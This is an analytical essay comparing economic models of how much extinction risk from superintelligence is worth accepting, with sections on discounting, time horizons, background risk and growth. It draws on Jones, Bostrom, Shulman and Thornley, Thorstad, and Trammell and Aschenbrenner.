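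Chevalier calls the need for significant spending on AI risk seemingly "incontrovertible" and doesn't conclude that Jones's value of life is wrong. Chevalier treats the asteroid figure as evidence of what governments do, which may differ from what they should do. People may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or they may struggle to judge very small probabilities. In a 2023 Pew survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense, so the low budget doesn't reflect public opposition.

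Free-riding is another possible explanation. A country that pays for asteroid defense gets only part of the benefit, and most countries spend almost nothing. Jones's model avoids this problem because everyone contributes the same share of income and everyone benefits. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI, where a country could also gain economically by continuing to develop risky systems while others hold back.

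## Counting only the people alive now

A planner who counts only the people alive today doesn't have to put a value on later generations. The count ends when the last of these people dies. Without AI, that will happen in a little over a century, but an AI that greatly lengthened lives could postpone it by tens of thousands of years. This difference in time horizon helps explain why two studies that both count present people can seem to give opposite advice. Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to make catastrophe slightly less likely. Bostrom finds that present people could gain from superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) even if it would very probably kill them.

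### What present lives justify spending

Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17% chance of a disaster that kills five billion people or more, which is at least five people in nine. If the danger is constant, the chance is at least 1.85% per decade. After a small adjustment for people who die of other causes first, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

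Their proposed program includes vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They itemize $320 billion of spending, with about $300 billion for countering biological threats and at most $10 billion for AI.

In the cautious version of the calculation, the program lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points:

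0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 lives saved in expectation

181,500 × $7 million per life = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion, discounted at 7% for ten years = $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. If they also use the government's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

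The discount rate has only a moderate effect because it applies to the ten years before the catastrophe. Lowering it from 7% to zero would double the benefit.

The least certain input is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which rests on judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit today's evidence, and claim that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. If only present Americans are counted, the program breaks even at a reduction of 0.077 points under the cautious assumptions, which leaves little room for error. With the higher value of life and the 3% rate, it breaks even at about 0.03 points.

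### Superintelligence as a longer life

Bostrom's paper, released in February 2026, measures the stakes in years of life. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured aging, everyone might face the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year.

With a constant yearly death rate m, the share of people still alive after t years is e^(−mt), and average remaining life is 1/m. The death rate without superintelligence, m₀, is therefore 1/40, or 2.5% a year. The rate after a successful launch, m₁, is 1/1,400. Launching immediately raises life expectancy if

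(1 − risk) × 1/m₁ > 1/m₀,

which gives

tolerated risk = 1 − m₁/m₀ = 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

Bostrom compares the choice to launch superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the tolerated risk would be 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people would otherwise have left, the tolerated risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%.

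The exact figure of 1,400 years matters little, because a remaining life of 200 years already gives a tolerated risk of 80%, and 400 years gives 90%.

These assumptions also make safety work more valuable. Lowering the chance of universal death by 0.1 percentage points adds about 15 days to average life expectancy if people have 40 years ahead of them, but 1.4 years if they have 1,400. But delay becomes very harmful. During each year of waiting, 2.5% of people die and miss the longer life, which lowers average life expectancy by about 34 years if the launch would have been safe. A pause that lowered the risk by only 0.1 points would be worthwhile only if it ended within about two weeks.

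The two studies therefore agree about the value of cheap safety measures. Shulman and Thornley count the deaths that AI might cause but not those it might prevent, so we cannot tell from their calculation whether delaying AI is worthwhile.

### Where the extra years fall

Nearly all of the gain in Bostrom's model comes after a normal lifespan would have ended. A successful launch adds 1,360 years to the average life, of which only about 60 fall within the next century. Half the survivors would still be alive after 970 years, and the last of eight billion people would die after roughly 32,000 years.

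Suppose the planner counts only the next 100 years. The annuity factor, with the death rate in place of the discount rate, gives 36.7 expected years of life without superintelligence and 96.5 with it. The tolerated risk then falls from 97% to 1 − 36.7/96.5, or 62%.

Discounting has a larger effect. Pure time preference, ρ, is added to both death rates, so with no cutoff

tolerated risk = 1 − (m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ) = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ).

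At a 3% discount rate this is 2.43/5.5, or 44%. The figures in the next table are new calculations from Bostrom's two death rates.

| Pure time preference | Count stops after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 94% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 61% | 89% | 90% |
| 1.5% | 51% | 61% | 61% |
| 3% | 42% | 44% | 44% |
| 5% | 32% | 32% | 32% |

A 3% discount rate lowers the tolerated risk by 53 percentage points, compared with 35 for a century cutoff. Adding the cutoff to a 3% discount rate lowers it by less than three more points. Discounting has a larger effect than the cutoff at rates above about 1.4%, but a much smaller effect at 0.2%.

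A shorter time horizon makes the planner more cautious in Bostrom's model. Without superintelligence, almost everyone alive today would be dead before the later centuries, so counting those centuries mostly adds to the gain from superintelligence. In Jones's singularity with bounded utility, a shorter horizon made the planner less cautious, because later centuries mostly added to the loss from extinction.

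At a 3% discount rate, even immortality would raise the tolerated risk only to 45%. If years after the launch were also twice as good as years now, the tolerated risk would rise to 72%.

Bostrom rejects the "full cup" view, which holds that years beyond a normal lifespan are worth little, though he accepts that it would make the best delay significantly longer. He argues that old age seems unattractive today because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that very old people value another year, but little evidence about the value of a 900th year of life.

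A milder assumption is that each extra year adds somewhat less value than the one before. Studies of how people value length of life suggest that doubling a lifespan makes it about 67% more valuable. With this adjustment and no discounting, the tolerated risk is still 93%. But the studies cover ordinary lifespans, so applying their results to 1,400 years is an extrapolation.

### How long to wait

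The 97% limit comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all. Most of Bostrom's paper concerns a more realistic choice, in which society can wait while researchers make the system safer. If the risk is 50% today and falls each year to 90% of its level the year before, launching now gives a life expectancy of 700 years, far better than never launching. Waiting a little over nine years raises it to about 910 years, because the lower risk outweighs the deaths during the wait.

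If the risk starts at p₀ and falls continuously at rate s, the best delay is

delay = (1/s) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + ρ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. The next table gives the best delay without discounting and then at 3%.

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None; none | None; none | 7 months; 8 months |
| 20% | None; none | 8 months; 2.6 years | 2.6 years; 2.6 years |
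| 50% | None; 29 years | 9.4 years; 11.3 years | 3.9 years; 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years; 76 years | 13.8 years; 15.8 years | 4.6 years; 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years; 93 years | 15.5 years; 17.4 years | 4.8 years; 4.9 years |

The published table gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but the correct figure is 31. A commenter on Bostrom's online version found the error by recalculating the table, and applying the formula confirms the correction.

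Discounting matters most when safety improves slowly. It reduces the value of the centuries that a launch might bring, so less is lost by postponing them, and a long wait for a small improvement becomes worthwhile. When the risk halves every year, the discount rate hardly changes the best time to launch. If safety never improves, the planner should launch at once if the risk is below the go/no-go limit and never launch otherwise. That limit is 97% without discounting and 44% at a 3% discount rate.

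The delay is shorter if life after the launch is better. If life is twice as good, the 29-year delay in the table falls to zero and the 11.3-year delay falls to 6.7 years.

Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a full system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one scenario, such a system is ready now. The risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% for the next year and more slowly after that. With 3% discounting, the best pause is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. If the system is five years away and society can speed up its development, speeding it up and then pausing before deployment is often best, a strategy Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

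The model can also include safety tests, in which case society launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. In Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing raises expected utility by at most 3.6%, partly because the assumed tests are infrequent and cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

### Children and later generations

People alive now also care about other people. Bostrom notes that grandparents might accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people might want an earlier one for the sake of their parents. These concerns may roughly cancel out, but they involve only relatives who already exist.

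Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected that Bostrom's analysis leaves out anyone who cares about future generations. Readers of the paper's online version added that many people simply don't want the world to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that these belong in an analysis of how to minimize extinction risk, which the paper leaves for future work.

Leaving them out changes the timing a lot. One reader reran Bostrom's model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%. Discounting at 3% extends the same delay to only 2.6 years. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the delay is at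 least 28 years in every case the reader tested.

How much people would give up is uncertain. In the online discussion, some readers cited falling birth rates and weak climate policy as signs that concern for distant generations is limited, while others cited rules for storing nuclear waste over hundreds of years as a sign of the opposite. Bostrom argued that governments act more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than as if they weigh all possible future people equally. A critic answered that giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic is right that the difference matters for the model, because even a 10% sacrifice changes the recommendation.

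### Other routes to a longer life

Bostrom assumes in the baseline that people have only 40 years left unless society builds superintelligence. If ordinary medicine could slow aging, people would lose less by waiting. Bostrom tests this by lowering the death rate before launch to 1/1,400 in the scenario where a full system is ready now. For an initial risk of 50%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate, and to 14.9 years at 1.5%.

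Some readers objected that the paper doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. A simple extension of the go/no-go model shows how much the estimate matters. Suppose that medicine will certainly give everyone still alive in 30 years the same 1,400-year life expectancy. In the model, 47% of today's population lives that long, so average life expectancy without superintelligence is about 682 years and the tolerated risk falls from 97% to 51%. If the breakthrough has a 50% chance, the tolerated risk is 74%.

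Readers also suggested cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. Bostrom thinks current preservation methods may already work, but very few people use them. Longevity medicine would be easier to spread but has advanced slowly. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which Bostrom sees as another reason to start any pause as late as possible.

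Bostrom adds that even if people lived longer, a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of order could still kill them while they waited for superintelligence. If people could become safe both individually and collectively, he thinks concern for those alive now would favor much slower and more cautious AI development.

### Unequal gains

Individuals differ widely from the average life expectancy of 40 years. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. The next table applies Bostrom's formulas to two people, one with 60 years left and one with 10. The last row assumes a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, without discounting.

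| | 60 years left | 10 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated risk, no discounting | 96% | 99% |
| Tolerated risk, 3% discounting | 34% | 76% |
| Best delay | 12.7 years | 4 months |

Without discounting, the two people's go/no-go limits are almost the same, because both have little to lose compared with 1,400 years. But they disagree strongly about timing, because the person with ten years left may not live to see a later launch. Discounting also opens a wide gap between their limits.

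Many governments give extra weight to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that doing so here would usually favor an earlier launch, because the sick and the elderly have less to lose and less time to wait. The "full cup" view would reverse part of this argument. It treats older people as having already had a full life, so the young, who could lose most of theirs, would have the stronger claim.

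Averages can also make very unequal outcomes look acceptable. In a note, Bostrom suggests that the risk could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The average life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than the current 40, so the launch would pass the go/no-go rule. A planner who cares how the years are distributed could reject this outcome even if they counted only people alive now.

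The calculation also assumes that every survivor gets the longer life. If only one in ten did, and the rest kept their 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the tolerated risk would be 77%. Bostrom mentions that citizens of leading countries might benefit more than others, but treats that question as outside the paper's scope.

### Whether the result should guide policy

Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and attempts to delay it could backfire. A pause might come too early, move research into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. Bostrom finds it less risky for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when competitors catch up. The lead is currently a few months at most, so the pause would be short.

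Häggström isn't satisfied with the disclaimer. He objects that publishing the calculation for people alive today first, and postponing the one for future generations, lets Bostrom distance himself from reckless conclusions while still giving them support. He fears that policymakers and AI executives will use the paper to justify moving faster. Bostrom conceded in the online discussion that people might well quote the paper this way. He defended studying one part of a complicated ethical question at a time, and said he would not endorse this perspective as the whole answer.

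The paper's wording gives critics some grounds for concern. Its conclusion begins by saying that the analysis takes the perspective of existing people, but two sentences later it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without repeating that qualification, which a reader could take as an unconditional verdict. The working paper also says it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, whereas the online version says "becomes plausible". The weaker wording fits the results better, because they depend on the discount rate, the chance of other medical breakthroughs and the size of the risk.

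Häggström's other main objection is that the paper doesn't discuss consent. He doubts ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey evidence. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but he doesn't demand unanimous agreement, which would amount to a ban.

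*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) cites polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, that found 64% of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. This suggests that developing superintelligence lacks majority consent in the United States, but the question, as reported, doesn't measure how much risk people would accept for a much longer life.

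When a reader raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that a surgical patient makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. The comparison is weaker for superintelligence because a patient who refuses surgery avoids its risks, while a person who objects to a launch would face the same chance of death as everyone else.

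## How long a surviving civilization is assumed to last

A planner who counts every future generation, applies no discount and sets no end date is still counting a limited future, because humanity might survive the arrival of AI and later die out from something else. This background risk determines how many years a surviving civilization can expect to last.

### Background risk as a horizon

If background risk is a constant q per year, humanity's chance of surviving t years is e^(−qt), and it survives for 1/q years on average.

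For a planner who doesn't discount, q therefore takes the place of the effective discount rate. In Jones's singularity, where AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once and utility has a ceiling (γ = 2), the tolerated risk becomes

tolerated risk = (1/7) × q/(q + 0.02).

The table applies this formula on the assumption that AI changes neither death rates nor background risk. The last column adds 2% discounting.

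| Yearly background risk | Average survival | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Tolerated risk, no discounting | Tolerated risk, 2% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% (20% a century) | 450 years | almost 0 | 1.4% | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.005% | 0.7% | 7.3% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 37% | 0.07% | 7.2% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 870,000 years | 99% | 0.0008% | 7.1% |

The last row uses an upper estimate of natural risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. The estimate is based on the record of large natural disasters and on how long other mammal species survive.

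Without discounting, assuming a background risk of 0.1% a year gives the same tolerated risk as counting the value of survival for only 1,000 years. Assuming this background risk therefore in effect sets a horizon, even if the model formally has none. With 2% discounting, neither assumption changes the tolerated risk much.

Under log utility, the planner again tolerates more risk when the future is longer. If growth is 10% with AI and 2% without it, and there is no discounting, the tolerated risk rises from 71% to 80% as background risk falls from 0.22% to 0.01% a year.

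### What it is worth to make one century safer

Background risk also affects the value of safety work. The philosopher David Thorstad examines this in *High risk, low reward*, building on models by Toby Ord and Tom Adamczewski. In the simplest version, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and carries the same extinction risk, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = v × (1 − r)/r.

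At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose that a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risk unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which adds up to v/r. So

value of the policy = (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

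The risk cancels out, as a 10% cut shows:

| Risk per century | Added chance of survival | Value of surviving this century | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5v | 0.1v |
| 2% | 0.2 points | 50v | 0.1v |
| 0.2% | 0.02 points | 500v | 0.1v |

When risk is higher, a policy can remove more of it, but there is less future to protect. Even a policy that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life.

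Thorstad argues that believing extinction risk is high undermines the belief that reducing it has astronomical value, though many people hold both beliefs. If policies remove a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction of the risk, they are worth less when the risk is high. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2% a century but only 0.005v when it is 20%.

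The better comparison depends on the policy. A screening system that catches one dangerous pathogen in ten prevents more deaths when attacks are frequent, so it removes a fraction of the risk, whereas a treaty that eliminates one particular weapon removes a fixed amount.

Thorstad considers several ways to restore the astronomical value. Removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth only N centuries. If the risk started at 20%, lowering it by 10% in every future century would be worth five ninths of a century, and lowering it by 90% would be worth 45 centuries. Assuming that each century is worth more than the last helps more, but mainly when risk is low. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5v at a 20% risk and 495v at 2%.

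Safety work may still be a good investment. Thorstad accepts that some projects may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, as Shulman and Thornley argue.

### A dangerous period that ends

The cancellation depends on giving this century and all later ones the same risk. If they differ, the value of the policy is

f × v × (risk this century / risk in later centuries).

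The policy is more valuable if the risk is high now, and less valuable only if the risk is high later. Someone can therefore believe that extinction risk is high and that reducing it is enormously important, provided they also expect the danger to pass soon. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a temporary period of danger a "time of perils".

Thorstad lets the dangerous period last N centuries at risk r, after which the risk falls to a lower level. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then

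f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × value of the safe future.

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and can never exceed v. The second part is the added chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of humanity's future once safe.

Take a 20% risk for two centuries, followed by a floor of 0.01% a year, which is about 1% a century. The safe future is worth 99.5 centuries. A 10% cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%, adds two percentage points to the chance of reaching the second century. Humanity survives that century with 80% probability, so the chance of reaching safety rises by 1.6 points. This gives

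0.016 × 99.5v = 1.59v,

and the dangerous centuries add 0.04v. The total of 1.63v is 16 times the 0.1v that the same policy is worth if the 20% risk never ends.

The results for other combinations, all with a 10% cut and a 20% risk during the dangerous period, are as follows.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
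| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The article's text gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1% and two dangerous centuries, but its table and formula give 16.

A long dangerous period removes almost all of the benefit, however safe the world would be afterwards. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving, because they have a 64% chance of reaching Monday. The second will almost certainly die within the year even if they survive today, so they do better to enjoy the time they have left.

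The same assumption changes the decision to adopt AI. If extinction risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01% per year, average survival is about 6,600 years, compared with about 450 if the risk stays at 20% per century. In the singularity scenario without discounting, this lowers the highest risk worth accepting from 1.4% to 0.1%. A safer later future makes protection more valuable and, when utility is bounded, makes risking survival harder to justify.

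### Whether later centuries will be safer

People who think today's risk is high usually attribute it to new technology, and later technology will be even more powerful. Thorstad therefore asks why the risk should fall, and finds the usual answers too weak.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord also hopes that countries will become more united and act for humanity as a whole. But a country with 5% of the world's population would protect only 20 times as many people if it considered everyone. Even if risk fell by the same factor, from 20% a century to 1%, the result would be the one in the top row of the table. More patient institutions could also help, but voters might reject a government far more patient than they are.

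Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for total existential risk. Colonies within the solar system would offer little protection against a hostile AI or an engineered disease that people could carry between planets. Colonies many light years away might offer more, but settling them would take millennia.

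Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage such risks. This is the most relevant route to safety for a model of AI, so doubts about whether wisdom or space settlement would make civilization safe don't establish that risk would stay high after a successful launch.

### Twenty futures with finite totals

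Rethink Priorities, a research organization, extended the simple model to 20 scenarios and counted in years instead of centuries. The scenarios combine five paths for the value of a year with four for extinction risk. Value can stay constant, grow linearly, quadratically or cubically, or rise towards a ceiling. Risk can stay constant, decline gradually, or fall after one or two dangerous periods ("great filters").

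The model also varies how long a policy's protection lasts, from one to 2,000 years. In one example, the yearly risk is 0.22% for a century and 0.01% afterwards, and the total includes only the first 10,000 years. Under these assumptions, a policy that halves the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 times the value of the present year.

Changing the later risk and removing the end date shows how the two limits interact. These figures are multiples of the present year's value, and all except the published 28.6 are new calculations.

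| Yearly risk after the first century | Count stops after 10,000 years | Count never stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 5 |
| 0.01% | 29 | 45 |
| 0.001% | 43 | 448 |
| 0.0001% | 45 | 4,480 |

If the annual risk of extinction after the dangerous century is 0.1%, humanity survives for another 1,000 years on average, so an end date 10,000 years away changes almost nothing. If the annual risk is 0.0001%, the average is a million years, and the same end date removes 99% of the value. The effective horizon is the shorter of the average survival time and the time until the end date.

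Rethink Priorities finds that the value of reducing risk is finite in all 20 scenarios, even if the universe lasts forever. This is because a constant risk lowers the chance of reaching each further year by a fixed percentage, while a value that grows with the square or cube of time rises by a shrinking percentage. The chance of survival therefore eventually falls faster than value grows. The proof fails if risk falls to zero or if value grows exponentially without limit.

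In the gradual-decline scenario, too, the risk never falls below some positive level, so the totals are finite partly because of how the researchers set up the scenarios. The totals can still be enormous. With one dangerous period, a safety policy is worth 11 million times as much if value grows cubically as it is if value stays constant.

One reader objected to the risk floor of 0.01% a year because it leaves humanity about a 10^−43 chance of lasting another million years, which amounts to assuming that a long-lived technological civilization is impossible. Even a civilization that had already lasted two million years would face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out in the next year. The reader suggested not extending a model with a constant risk of 1/n a year much beyond n years.

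The researcher responsible for the model answered that the same floor gives a 99% chance of surviving each century, which doesn't sound pessimistic, and that risk could rise as well as fall. Both descriptions are correct, because a risk that seems small over one century compounds into a severe one over a million years. Another participant cited a guess that the long-run risk is one in a million per century. With that figure, the 10% cut in the two-century example would be worth 16,000 centuries instead of 1.6.

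Uncertainty about the floor on yearly risk matters as much as its size. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.0001%. The average risk is about 0.005%, which corresponds to a survival time of about 20,000 years. But the expected survival time is 10,000 years at the higher risk and a million at the lower, so the overall expectation is 505,000 years. The lower risk accounts for most of that expectation even if a planner considers it fairly unlikely.

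The same reader gave a more extreme example, in which the risk per century is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be any number from 0% to 100%. The chance of lasting n centuries is then 1/(n + 1), or about one in 10,000 for a million years. Adding up these chances over all centuries gives an infinite expected survival time, although the chance of surviving forever is zero. A planner with these beliefs again gets infinite totals, even though risk never falls in any possible world.

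### When survival for ever is possible

Trammell and Aschenbrenner study the chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe. It depends on cumulative risk, the sum of the risks in all future years:

chance of surviving for ever = e^(−cumulative risk).

Gan illustrates the formula with a risk of 1% a month. Over a year the cumulative risk is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is about 11%.

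A constant yearly risk, however small, adds up without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Humanity can survive for ever only if cumulative risk is finite, which requires yearly risk to fall towards zero fast enough. If yearly risk starts at 0.1% and halves every century, cumulative risk is 0.14 and humanity has an 87% chance of surviving for ever. That chance is zero if the risk falls only in inverse proportion to time, reaching half its starting level after 1,000 years and a quarter after 3,000, because cumulative risk still grows without limit.

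Wealth could produce the necessary decline. In the December 2024 version of the paper, technology, A, grows at 2% a year and sets the most that people could consume. Society consumes a share x of this amount and gives up the rest for safety, through research or bans on dangerous products. The yearly risk is

a constant × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0.

Better technology raises the risk if x stays the same. But because β is larger than α, a society that keeps its consumption constant and puts all further growth into safety becomes steadily safer.

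While people are poor, a planner gives up no consumption for safety, and risk rises. As they get richer, survival becomes worth more compared with consumption, as it does in Jones's model, so the planner starts giving up consumption for safety and risk eventually falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar pattern for pollution as countries grow richer.

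Risk falls fast enough for survival only if γ is above 1. With log utility (γ = 1), risk falls in inverse proportion to time, which is too slow. With γ below 1, consumption stays so attractive that risk settles at a positive level.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner run a simulation with γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 2%. They set today's risk at 0.1% a year, a figure from the Stern Review, and choose the other inputs so that risk starts falling in about 25 years. Civilization then has about a 65% chance of surviving forever. A planner who gives very little weight to distant centuries still protects them, because safety also benefits people in the near future.

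After 325 years, according to a recalculation from the model's formulas, society sacrifices all but about 2.5% of its potential consumption, which still leaves around 17 times what people consume today.

Thorstad's criticism of the Kuznets curve addresses a 2020 version by Aschenbrenner, in which consumption drives risk, and objects that the worst dangers come from technology itself. In the newer model, technology raises risk directly, and its authors believe it withstands this criticism.

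Thorstad raises a second objection that is harder to answer. He doubts that society can always buy safety, since protective technology may be dangerous too. Ord, for example, considers research on deflecting asteroids a bad idea because people could use the technology to steer one towards Earth. In the newer model, this means doubting that β is larger than α, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that without this condition, humanity can avoid catastrophe only if consumption falls to zero. They chose both numbers for illustration, so the simulation can't show that the condition holds.

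The third objection is that governments may not choose the best policy. Each country would rather let others pay for safety, and elections reward quick results. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this limit too. If policy is bad enough, growth may fail to lower risk or may even raise it.

### Why faster growth may improve the odds

If risk depends on the level of technology, faster growth shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous level, so doubling the speed of growth halves the cumulative risk. In the simulation, that would raise the chance of survival from 65% to at least 81%. Faster growth also makes people willing to pay for safety sooner, and the prospect of a richer future gives them a reason to protect it now.

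Jumping ten years ahead in technology today raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping technological progress would freeze the yearly risk at a positive level, making eventual catastrophe certain.

Very slow growth can have the same result. With the simulation's inputs, survival remains possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time, so growth by a fixed amount each year would not be enough.

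These results concern state risk, which comes from having dangerous technology in the world, rather than transition risk, which comes from developing new technology. Gan makes the same distinction for AI models. Slowing down spreads the same progress over more months, which adds state risk. It leaves transition risk unchanged if each step is equally dangerous at any speed, but lowers it if rapid development makes each step more dangerous.

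Suppose that humanity has to get through a fixed amount of dangerous technological development, that state risk is constant during this period, and that yearly transition risk rises with the square of the growth rate. The safest growth rate is the one that makes the two yearly risks equal. If state risk is 0.1% a year and transition risk is 0.025% a year at today's 2% growth, the safest rate is 4%. If transition risk at 2% growth is 0.4% instead, the safest rate is 1%.

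The December 2025 version of the paper reaches the same conclusion in general terms. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes the paper's statement that the safest growth rate can be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". 2PM goes too far in concluding that society escapes risk by moving faster, not by waiting, because the safest rate can be positive and still lower than the current one.

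The argument is also not a case against regulation. In the December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that growth lowers risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. They assume that all technologies affecting risk speed up together. In one of their examples, dangerous technology accelerates while protective measures keep their old pace, and the chance of survival drops to zero. A boom in AI could resemble that example more than a balanced acceleration.

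### What the model settles without valuing the far future

In the abstract of the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, they find no tradeoff between consumption and cumulative risk, because faster growth makes people richer and long-term survival more likely. A planner would therefore choose to speed up growth whether they valued the far future at a thousand years of present welfare or a billion.

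Above the safest growth rate, faster growth increases both consumption and risk, so the planner again needs to know what survival is worth. The model therefore shows which way to move from a low growth rate, but not how far beyond the safest rate to go.

A planner with a short time horizon could still reject the faster path. In the simulation, the ten-year jump brings a period of rising risk closer, and the benefit comes later, when risk is falling. A new calculation from the paper's formulas shows that the jump raises the chance of catastrophe within the next 50 years by about 0.3 percentage points and lowers the cumulative chance only over horizons longer than about a century.

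## What a surviving future is assumed to be worth

Two civilizations that last equally long can still differ greatly in value. A model therefore needs assumptions about how good each surviving year is, how many people enjoy it, and what a catastrophe leaves behind. Most of the models above assume that a catastrophe leaves nothing.

### A zero point fitted to today

With γ = 2, yearly utility in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Jones fits the constant 7 to today's value of life. Without it, utility would be negative at every level of consumption, and everyone would count as better off dead.

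The model applies the same value of 7 in every later century. At a 2% effective discount rate, the future without AI is worth 325 units. Of these, 300 come from people being alive at today's living standards, and all later growth adds only 25. The estimated loss from extinction therefore depends mainly on what Americans now pay to avoid small risks of death.

Those payments are uncertain. The US Department of Transportation's range of $7 million to $16.5 million per life makes a year of life worth between 4.4 and 10.3 years of consumption. For the singularity, the tolerated risk is 9.3% at the low end of that range and 4.4% at the high end. At this discount rate, varying the value of life across that range changes the tolerated risk more than extending the horizon does, since counting all future years instead of a century lowers it only from 8.1% to 7.1%.

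Jones fits the utility curve at one point, average American consumption of $40,000 a year, and it gives strange results far below that. With γ = 2, utility reaches zero at about $5,700 a year, so the formula treats living on less than that as worse than death. With γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,100, close to the world's output per person of around $12,000 in 2021. With log utility, it is only about $100. These thresholds matter if a catastrophe leaves survivors in poverty, but hardly at all if everyone keeps getting richer.

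Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence consumption, which makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption with log utility and about 47,000 years of consumption with γ = 2.

Both methods also use the value of one person's life to estimate the value of extra people. What someone pays to stay alive shows that continuing to live is good for that person, but not how much better the world becomes when another person is born.

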